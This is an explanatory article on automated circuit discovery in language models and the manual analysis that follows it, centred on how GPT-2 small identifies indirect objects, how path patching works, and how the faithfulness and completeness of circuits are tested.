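# The manual analysis that follows automated circuit discovery in language models

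## What a discovery algorithm returns and what it leaves unexplained

Automated circuit discovery is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow. A researcher picks a language model and one narrow behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and an algorithm searches the model for the components that matter to that behaviour and the connections between them. The algorithm returns a circuit, which is a subgraph of the model's computation that accounts for most of the behaviour.

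A discovery algorithm returns a circuit's parts and the connections between them, but not what each part does. Working out each part's role, and how the roles combine to produce the model's answer, is a separate task called functional interpretation. In *S^3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) treat discovery and interpretation as the two stages of current practice, and they object that interpretation still relies heavily on subjective human judgment. There are many tools for discovery, and the software library *CircuitKIT* (2026) offers thirteen algorithms through one interface. Explaining a circuit, however, has typically taken several researchers and substantial time, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026).

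### The model as a graph

The models in question are transformers, as are nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token that could come next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, but the model's components communicate by reading from it and adding to it.

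Components are either attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another, or MLP layers, which transform information within a single position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has become the field's standard test case, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Researchers number layers and heads from zero and write "head 9.6" for head 6 in layer 9.

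A component's output stays in the residual stream unless something later cancels it, so components many layers later can still read it. A transformer's graph therefore has a possible edge from every component to every component downstream of it. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) puts the total for GPT-2 small at 32,491 edges. The total is that high because each attention head counts as three receivers, one each for its query, key and value inputs.

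The query and the key decide where a head looks. At each position the head computes a query from the residual stream, compares it with a key from every position up to and including that one, and turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The value decides what the head picks up at the positions it looks at, and an output matrix decides how the head writes that back into the stream. With xᵢ for the stream at position i, and leaving out a scaling constant:

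- weight on position j, seen from position i: Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)
- what the head writes at position i: Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

An attention head uses different matrices to determine where it attends and what it writes, and Elhage and colleagues stress that one can study the two separately. A plot of the attention pattern may therefore show that a head attends to a name without showing whether it writes the name itself, the name's position in the sentence, or a signal against repeating it.

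### Measuring what a component contributes

Any search for the important parts of a model needs a measure of how well the model performs, usually the logit difference. A logit is the model's raw score for a token before conversion to a probability, and the logit difference is the right token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong token. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, gives GPT-2 small a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and "John" gets 15.35. The difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "John" (70% against 4.5%).

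Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. A component that raises the logits of both names equally doesn't change it, so it isolates the choice between the names from the general expectation that a name comes next. It is also close to additive. A component can easily shift the logit difference by a fixed amount, but its effect on a probability depends on the starting probability. For example, adding two units to a token's logit can raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty.

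Ablation, the crudest way to test a component, replaces its output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, to see whether the logit difference drops. A drop shows that the component matters for something, but zeros remove all the information in the output, relevant or not. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces the output with the same component's output on another prompt.

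A pair of prompts in the tutorial shows the arithmetic. On "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the logit difference, Mary minus John, is 3.34. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes John the right answer, and the difference, still Mary minus John, becomes −3.20. To measure one head's effect, we save its output on the altered prompt, then run the model on the original prompt with that head's output replaced by the saved one. If this lowered the logit difference from 3.34 to 1.70 (1.70 is an invented figure), the drop would be 1.64 of the 6.54 between the two prompts, or about a quarter of the effect of changing the name.

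The choice of prompts determines what such a test can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching activations from a prompt about Joe Biden into one about which country Angela Merkel leads. This exposes components that handle the person but misses those that establish that the answer should be a country, because the model needs them equally for both prompts.

The direction of an activation swap determines what it tests. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Researchers can also limit a swap to a chosen route between two components, which is called path patching.

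### From three steps to an algorithm

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote down the workflow that earlier circuit studies had followed by hand:

1. Choose a behaviour, a dataset of prompts that brings it out, and a metric. One of their examples is the Greater-Than task. After "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small favours two-digit endings above 17, and the metric is the probability it gives to those endings minus the probability it gives to the others.
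2. Choose the granularity of the graph. The nodes can be whole heads and MLP layers, or the query, key and value of each head, or single neurons, or a separate copy of each component for every token position.
3. Patch again and again, removing every component and connection that the behaviour can do without.

Researchers then go round the loop with slightly different data or a different granularity until the explanation satisfies them.

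Conmy and colleagues automated the patching step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It needs both ordinary prompts and a matching set of corrupted prompts on which the behaviour is absent. For Greater-Than, the corrupted prompts have a start year ending in 01, so almost any two-digit ending is valid for the end year. The algorithm also needs a threshold, τ, and a measure of how much the pruned model differs from the full one. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions, Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), where P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the full and pruned models, respectively, give to token t. It is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise.

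ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, testing each component's incoming edges one by one. It replaces the value an edge carries with the value from the corrupted prompt, runs the model, and computes how much the KL divergence has risen. If the rise is smaller than the threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge; otherwise the edge stays. For example, suppose τ is 0.0575, as in one of the ACDC paper's runs, and the divergence is 0.20. If replacing an edge's value raises the divergence to 0.23, ACDC removes that edge and measures the next rise from 0.23. Small losses can therefore add up. Each decision also depends on the earlier removals, so the order of the tests can affect the result, as it did in one of the paper's tasks.

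Gradient-based methods estimate the effect of all these cuts at once. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduces edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in the value an edge carries by the gradient of the metric with respect to that value. Two forward passes and one backward pass score every edge, and the researcher keeps the top k. A variant in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combines gradients from about five points between the clean and corrupted inputs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this is because a single gradient underestimates an important edge wherever the metric is locally flat.

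In a small test model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between these scores and the effects they measured by real patching (R² = 0.27), which makes the scores a poor guide to how much any one edge contributes. The method still recovered human-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, so it seems good enough to rank edges.

### What comes out

Every method returns a list of edges, normally with a score for each. A line in the list gives a sender, a receiver and a score, such as "MLP 0 → value input of head 6.9: 0.021" (the score here is invented). On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges when run with the task's own probability metric instead of KL divergence. All 68 belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, and together they involved all five of its component types. As Conmy and colleagues encoded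 it, that circuit has 262 edges, so by this standard the list had no false positives but missed 194 edges. They warn that human-made circuits probably contain superfluous edges and lack some important ones, which makes the standard itself unreliable.

Reducing 32,000 candidate edges to 68 is a real achievement, but the automation stops there. Conmy et al. (2023) write that after isolating the subgraph, the researcher "can formulate and test hypotheses about the functions implemented by each node". They call automating that part an exciting direction for later work. Newer search tools mostly stop at the same point. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to prune GPT-2 small's graph and states that it automates only the search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) diagrams the manual and automated procedures side by side, and only the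 manual one includes a step for interpreting each component's role. The automated one scores edges, selects a subgraph and tests whether it reproduces the model's performance.

Zheng and colleagues try to bring interpretation into the search. Their method measures how much a component changes the similarities between tokens, then labels it "functional" if it changes them a lot and "passthrough" if it mostly relays what it receives. A head that passes on the previous token and a head that passes on which name is the subject of the sentence are both labeled passthrough, though an explanation of the model would have to distinguish them. The authors deliberately gave up that detail so that a program could assign roles on any task.

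### The questions an analyst inherits

An edge in the list shows that one component's output affects another, but not what information passes between them. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example from the sentences about John and Mary. Patching the residual stream shows that the information about who is giving the bag is at the second mention of the name until about layers 7 and 8, then moves to the end of the sentence. Two different mechanisms would produce this pattern. The model could check at the second mention whether the name is a repeat and send the result onward, or it could send the name itself, and a later head could copy every earlier name except that one. The patching result doesn't distinguish between them because it tracks where the information goes, not what the model does with it.

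The algorithm also leaves attention patterns partly unexplained. An edge into a head's query or key shows which earlier component influences where the head attends. Analysts need further experiments to determine whether the match between query and key depends on a word's identity, its position, or the fact that it has occurred before. These experiments usually use prompts that vary one of these properties and hold the others fixed.

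The list of components also isn't grouped by function. Ten heads may do one job together. One head may also do different jobs at different token positions, which a graph cannot show unless it separates positions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* defines the goal of circuit analysis as producing such groups, each with a shared function and a description in plain language.

Finally, an analyst cannot simply infer from the edges what algorithm the parts carry out together. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models by repeatedly running ACDC on a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in a sequence. Even repeated runs under the same conditions returned different subgraphs. Yet the circuits worked on each other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model, a core of edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.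 An analyst who assumed that each different subgraph implemented a different algorithm would have described several mechanisms when, as far as these tests could detect, there was only one.

### Missing parts

The list may omit components that an explanation needs, and one known gap is components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of the correct name in the John-and-Mary task, and disabling them improves performance. A search that keeps an edge only when cutting it hurts the logit difference therefore discards them, and ACDC with that metric failed to find them at any threshold. KL divergence penalises change in either direction, so it can catch them in principle, but Conmy and colleagues recovered them only by lowering the threshold τ to about 0.004. The circuit then grew to 443 edges and included several heads that the manual study had not reported.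 Omitting the harmful components also distorts the performance figures because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a circuit with half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can look like a full recovery.

The other gap is redundancy. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which two heads each output 1 and an MLP layer computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The MLP layer acts as an OR gate, so the result is 1 if either head is on. When ACDC switches off the first head, the result is still 1, so it discards that edge. When it then switches off the second head as well, the result drops to 0, so it keeps that edge. The resulting circuit has one input where the model has two, and which one it includes depends on the order of the search. A gradient method does worse and misses both inputs, because with both heads on, a small change to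 either has no effect and the gradient is zero.

Something similar happens in real models. When a researcher disables one of the heads that copy the right name to the output, backup heads that had been contributing little partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect, which makes the original head look much less important than it is.

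Denoising finds both inputs of an OR gate, because restoring either one is enough to bring the behaviour back. It misses the inputs of an AND gate, because restoring only one of them has no effect. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore run the search in both directions and compare the results. Edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, and edges found both ways contribute independently. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, the comparison also helps the analyst start grouping the heads, since the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function. The repaired circuits reproduced the model's performance about as well as the ordinary ones did, so an analyst can't tell from that score when half of a redundant pair is missing.

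## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out by hand how GPT-2 small completes the John-and-Mary sentences. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the result the most studied circuit in any language model. Its published head roles now serve as a reference answer for automated analysts, as in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. ACDC did not exist yet, so Wang's team had to find a few heads, work out what those heads did, and use the answer to decide where to search next.

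### The task and its two sets of prompts

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is its indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The team chose it partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

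The prompts come from 15 sentence templates, filled in with common first names, places and objects that are each a single token. Either person can come first in the opening clause. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name gets an average probability of 49%, since the model also assigns some probability to continuations that aren't names.

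The second set of prompts uses the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no single right answer. The team uses these prompts whenever they disable part of the model. To knock out a head at some position, they replace its output with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. The average keeps the information those prompts share, such as that a name comes next, and loses what varies between them, such as which name.

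### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching can't show whether a head acts on the output itself or only through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. It needs a two-name prompt, the matching three-name prompt, a sender (one attention head) and one or more receivers. A receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head, or the residual stream at the very end of the model. The procedure takes four runs:

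1. Run the model on the three-name prompt and save all activations.
2. Run it on the two-name prompt and save all activations.
3. Run it on the two-name prompt again, giving the sender its output from the three-name prompt and holding every other head at its output from run 2. MLP layers recompute as normal. Save the value that reaches each receiver.
4. Run it on the two-name prompt once more, replacing only the receivers' values with those saved in run 3. Everything downstream recomputes, and the logit difference at the end gives the result.

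Holding the other heads fixed in run 3 blocks every route that passes through a third head. This leaves only the sender's direct influence on the receiver, where "direct" includes routes through MLP layers. The team averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later developed path patching into a general formalism for claims about where a behaviour is located. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares models trained in different languages, calls it the most standard technique in the field but adds that on its own it only identifies important heads. Wang and colleagues therefore followed each round of patching with experiments designed for the heads it had identified.

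### The heads that write the answer

The team started at the output, with the final residual stream as the receiver and each head in turn as the sender, at the last word of the prompt ("to"). Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads favour the right name, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so those two work against it.

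To explain the three helpful heads, the team first looked at their attention patterns. From the last word, the heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, Mary in the example. This led the team to hypothesize that the heads attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to, but the attention patterns support only the first part.

One test of copying used 500 ordinary prompts. Each token has a direction in the residual stream that raises its logit, and the dot product of a head's output with that direction measures how strongly the head promotes the token. The more a head attended to a name, the more strongly it promoted that name, with a correlation above 0.81.

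The other test, the copy score, measures whether a head would copy a name if it attended only to that name, regardless of where it actually attends. The team took the residual stream at the name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into logits. They then checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. It was in more than 95% of 1,000 samples for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called these three heads name mover heads.

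The copy score also determined the next step in the analysis. If these heads copy any name they attend to, then they must output Mary rather than John because they attend more to Mary, and the rest of the explanation has to show why they do.

The two harmful heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but make the model less likely to predict them. Their copy score, computed with the sign of the matrices flipped, is 98%, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they keep the model from being too confident, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

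The name "negative name mover" turned out to be too narrow for head 10.7. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the head on ordinary web text and found that it suppresses copying almost everywhere. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it counteracts the earlier layers' prediction of "love", which makes "war" more likely. An ablation that left the head only this mechanism preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. On the IOI task, the name that the name movers copy is the right answer, so the head lowers the right answer's logit and seems harmful even though it is generally useful. McDougall and colleagues could not say why such heads form, and hedging is still one of their candidate reasons.

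The role of negative heads may also differ between models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium and found one active negative head, 19.1. The paper suggests this head lowers the score of the subject, which is the wrong answer, without interfering with the other name movers.

### The heads that direct attention away from the subject

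A name mover's attention depends on its queries and keys. Wang and colleagues excluded the keys by argument rather than by experiment. Each position in the transformer can only receive information from itself and earlier positions, so the key for "Mary", which comes from early in the sentence, can't reflect the later repetition of "John". The query comes from the last word, where information from the whole sentence is available.

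They therefore ran path patching again with the name movers' queries as receivers. Four heads stood out: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the team patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". So these heads normally reduce attention to the subject, and the team called them S-inhibition heads. S-inhibition heads attend from the last word to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51.

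None of this shows what information the S-inhibition heads write. Wang and colleagues distinguish a token signal, which would pass on the subject's name, from a position signal, which would pass on where the subject was first mentioned. The token signal amounts to "avoid John". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) paraphrases the position signal as "Don't attend to the name in first/second position". Both signals lead to the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so Wang and colleagues needed prompts where the two lead to different answers.

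They made these by altering the original sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

- Replacing both names with random ones, in the same arrangement, keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant.
- Swapping the names in the opening clause ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") keeps the token signal and reverses the position signal.
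- Making Mary the giver ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to") reverses both.

Combining these changes gives six kinds of prompt. For each one, the team saved the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, inserted them into a run on the original prompt, and measured the logit difference:

| | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original token signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
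| Random token signal | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed token signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing only the position signal makes the model give the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Reversing only the token signal halves the difference between the two logits, but the right name's logit is still higher. The two effects are nearly additive. The logit difference is approximately 2.31P + 0.99T, where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed token signal. The average error is 7% of the baseline logit difference. For example, the formula predicts 2.31 for the original position signal with a random token signal, and the measured value is 2.45. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this equation as its causal model of the task.

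The equation gives the size of the position signal but not its content. Wang and colleagues expected the content to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of the subject. As evidence, they took the S-inhibition outputs from prompts with a longer opening, which shifts every name but leaves that distance unchanged. The logit difference barely changed (3.57 against 3.56). This rules out absolute position, but the signal could still be something other than distance, because the longer opening also left the order of the names and the words around them unchanged.

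*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) gave a better account of the position signal. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to break activations down into features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. In layer 5, the researchers found three features whose removal noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three responded to repeated words that had earlier appeared just before or just after "and". The researchers therefore proposed that the position signal is simply which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

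They tested the idea without the autoencoder, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the subject. The replacements came from prompts with different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where zeroing the outputs counts as 0%. Replacements from prompts that differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and" preserved 43%. The distance hypothesis predicts the reverse, since only the first set of prompts changed the distance between the mentions. But 43% is well above zero, so "and" is probably not the only cue.

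### The heads that detect the repeated name

The S-inhibition heads write information about where the subject was first mentioned, but they attend to its second mention, so some earlier head must have already brought that information there. Wang and colleagues looked for such heads by path patching into the S-inhibition heads' inputs. They found that the values mattered most, and identified four heads acting at the second "John". Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", while 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after it.

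The team hypothesised that heads 0.1 and 3.0 are duplicate token heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and record its position. The other pair, 5.5 and 6.9, matched a known type called induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If the text contained A followed by B, and A has just appeared again, an induction head attends to B and predicts it. It relies on a previous token head, which records at each position what the preceding token was. If 5.5 and 6.9 were induction heads, they should rely on such heads too. Path patching into their keys, at the word after the first "John", identified heads 2.2 and 4.11, which both attend mainly to the previous token.

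To see whether these roles hold outside the IOI templates, the team gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Such a sequence has no names and no grammar, so a head that shows its usual pattern is responding to the repetition itself. They measured three kinds of attention:

- From each token in the second half to its earlier copy, which a duplicate token head should show. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 ranked in the top three of the model's 144 heads.
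- From each token in the second half to the token after its earlier copy, which an induction head should show. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 ranked in the top five.
- From each token to the one immediately before it. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the two highest scores.

An induction head should also promote the token it attends to, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 both ranked in the top 20 on this measure. For the duplicate token heads, the test confirms where they attend but not that they output positional information.

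To test what the duplicate token and induction heads write, the team again used patching, replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from prompts with an altered position signal. The logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads in the same way. Using prompts with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop. The early heads therefore supply the position signal and almost none of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads may get the name directly from the second "John", since they attend to it.

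This is an odd role for an induction head. Induction heads usually predict the next word, which after the second "John" would be "went", and that prediction doesn't help with the IOI task. The TransformerLens tutorial, a quick replication of the study, describes induction heads as overkill here, because the model has simpler heads for detecting duplicates. The tutorial's guess is that the model reuses induction heads because they activate only on repeated tokens. It also reports that many of GPT-2 small's induction heads play no part in the task, for unknown reasons. Kissane and colleagues offer a possible reason for one of these, head 5.1. It responds strongly only when at least two tokens in a row have repeated, whereas head 5.5 responds strongly to one, and in most IOI prompts only the name repeats.

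The same tutorial roughly checks the division of labour among the heads by patching each head's attention patterns and values separately. The heads that detect repetition and the name movers mattered through their attention patterns, and the S-inhibition heads through their values. The explanation predicts this, because the first two groups attend to different positions in different prompts, while the S-inhibition heads always attend to the second mention and pass on the information there.

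Three weaker heads also contribute through the S-inhibition heads' keys. The team called 5.8 and 5.9 fuzzy induction heads and 0.10 a fuzzy duplicate token head because their attention is spread over several words. Head 0.10 fails the random-token test. In ordinary web text, it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier mention. A test on random tokens can therefore miss a head that detects only repeated names.

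In early versions of the study, knocking out the induction and duplicate token heads seemed to make little difference. The team was replacing each head's output with its average over two-name prompts, all of which repeat a name. The average no longer identified the repeated name, but it still carried the information that a name had been repeated, which was enough to hide the effect of the knockout. Switching to three-name prompts removed that information as well. With the original averages, a circuit missing an entire stage of the algorithm would still have scored well.

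### Backup heads

Most roles in the circuit belong to several heads. To check for name movers they might have missed, Wang and colleagues simultaneously knocked out the three they had found, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

The team disabled the name movers, repeated the path patching, and found that other heads had taken over. They selected the eight with the largest effects, a cutoff they acknowledged was arbitrary, and called them backup name mover heads. Before the knockout, four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behaved much like weak name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to both names and copied both, while 11.2 and 9.7 attended more to the subject.

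The tutorial shows the same effect with a single head. On the tutorial's eight prompts, head 9.9 contributes 2.99 of the original 3.55 logit difference, so removing it should leave about 0.57, but the logit difference only falls to 2.92. Part of the compensation comes from negative head 10.7, whose negative contribution shrinks by about 1, and part from backup head 10.10, which adds about 0.8.

McDougall and colleagues traced 39% of the compensation for missing name movers to the two negative heads. Copy suppression explains this, because these heads suppress "Mary" less when nothing is predicting it strongly. The backup heads compensate by copying the name themselves. They attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, so removing the name movers makes them attend to it more. It is unclear how they detect the copying. For most backup heads, removing the part of the name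 movers' output that directly promotes the name made little difference, so they must be responding to something else in that output.

Rescaling in the model can also compensate for a removed head. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If removing a head's output shrinks the stream, the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) identifies this as a contributor to compensation on general text. In the tutorial's example, the rescaling amplified the remaining outputs by only about 4%, far too little to explain the result.

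Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. However, in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout.

"Backup" may also misdescribe what these heads are for. Kissane and colleagues found that head 10.2 helps copy digits from earlier in a text and complete the random strings at the end of web addresses. They estimate that about 90% of GPT-2 small's heads do at least two unrelated things. The roles in the IOI circuit describe what each head does on one kind of sentence. Copy suppression is unusual because researchers have also checked it on general text.

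### Testing the circuit as a whole

The finished circuit has 26 heads: three name movers, two negative name movers, eight backup name movers, four S-inhibition heads, four induction heads, three duplicate token heads and two previous token heads. Each head belongs to the circuit only at certain positions, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. The team tested the circuit by removing parts of the model and by building prompts that repeat both names, which should confuse a mechanism that looks for duplicates.

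Faithfulness compares F(C), the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit C is knocked out, with F(M), the average logit difference of the full model M. F(M) is 3.56 and F(C) is 0.46 lower, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness can't reveal that a circuit includes only one of two redundant mechanisms, so Wang and colleagues added two criteria.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same parts are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where C∖K means the circuit without K. If the circuit includes only one of two redundant mechanisms and K is that mechanism, removing K leaves the circuit with neither mechanism while the model still has the other, so the score is large. Chen and colleagues point out that the test doesn't detect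 every omission. If two components are useful only in combination and the circuit includes just one, removing that one from the model makes the other useless too, so the comparison doesn't reveal the missing component.

**Minimality** requires that, for each head v in the circuit, there is some set K of other heads such that removing v as well as K makes a substantial difference; that is, |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Removing K first matters because redundancy can hide a head's contribution. For example, after the other three S-inhibition heads are removed, removing head 8.10 lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24.

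All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but the test only required an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 showed such an effect only after the team removed the name movers and negative heads, and even then each changed the logit difference by only 0.04 (0.45 versus 0.41). The score also uses the absolute value of the change, so a head can count as necessary even if the circuit does better without it. For example, with 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing name mover 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

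Completeness was harder to establish. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. When the team chose K at random, or removed one whole class of heads at a time, the scores were small. They then built K greedily, repeatedly drawing ten of the remaining heads at random and adding whichever one changed the result most. This produced scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. Under those removals the circuit and the model behave quite differently, so the circuit must be missing something. It is hard to tell what from these sets, because they mix heads from several classes. One set consisted of name movers 9.6 and 9.9, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, and previous token head 2.2.

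The team also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the negative, backup and fuzzy heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, making it more faithful than the 26-head circuit, which was off by 0.46. But when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the full model did much better than the small circuit, which showed that the small circuit was incomplete. The greedy search found similarly large failures in both circuits, so the evidence for the larger one comes from the easier completeness tests.

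The 87% faithfulness score is also less reliable than it looks. Miller and colleagues got substantially different scores when they made small changes to the method. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from individual three-name prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token position instead of only at those the circuit specifies. It rose when they cut individual connections instead of whole heads, and when they did this and kept to the circuit's token positions, the median was well over 100%. They find this last result the most worrying because that version of the test best matches what Wang and colleagues claim.

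Scores also vary between prompts. The middle half can span up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) instead compares circuits with randomly drawn ones. It covers this circuit and five others, and finds that the ones researchers discovered by hand meet the ideal criteria to varying degrees.

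### Unfinished checks

Wang and colleagues list several checks they skipped for lack of time. They wanted to examine the duplicate token heads' query and key matrices to see whether the heads detect matching tokens, and their value and output matrices to see whether they copy positions. They had also planned a fuller analysis of the induction heads' weights, and they did not investigate how an induction head's output serves as a position signal. The name movers' copying is the best-supported role in the circuit, partly because the copy score tests it directly on the weights, while the heads that detect repetition have no equivalent test.

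They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second mention of the subject, and they barely studied the MLP layers. Knocking out any one MLP layer after the first does little harm, but knocking out all of those layers together takes the logit difference to −1.1, so the model prefers the wrong name. The circuit leaves every MLP layer running, so its 87% includes whatever they contribute.

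Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* collects further questions from two of the study's authors, including what the name movers and duplicate token heads do outside this task. One suggestion is to study GPT-Neo, a model of the same size that identifies indirect objects by combining MLP layers instead.

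## New prompts that tested the indirect object explanation

Wang's team summarised their circuit as a three-step algorithm: find the names, remove any that occurs more than once, and output the one that remains. This works on every prompt from the original templates, because exactly one name repeats in each. If both names repeat, the second step removes both, leaving no name to output. But if John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone, a human reader can still tell that the recipient is Mary. Prompts like this therefore distinguish the algorithm from other rules that fit the original prompts equally well, such as "output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause".

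### Repeating both names

Wang and colleagues ran this test themselves by inserting a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", into their templates. As a control, they inserted such sentences about the subject instead, so John appeared three times and Mary once.

| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
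| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The team used the explanation to find a real weakness, and the control rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause. This supports the explanation only modestly, since the team concedes that someone could have found such simple prompts without knowing the circuit.

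But the model also preferred the right name in 76.6% of cases where the algorithm gives no answer. A model that relied only on detecting repeats would do no better than chance here, so GPT-2 small must have some other way to tell the two names apart. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but did not analyse the mechanism further.

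### A circuit that did better than the model

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such prompts. One variant mentions Mary twice, by inserting "Mary was happy" after the trip to the store, and another adds a third mention ("Mary sat on a bench"). They used 200 prompts of each kind and measured the average logit difference for the full model, for the original circuit, and for an extended circuit that they built afterwards:

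| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

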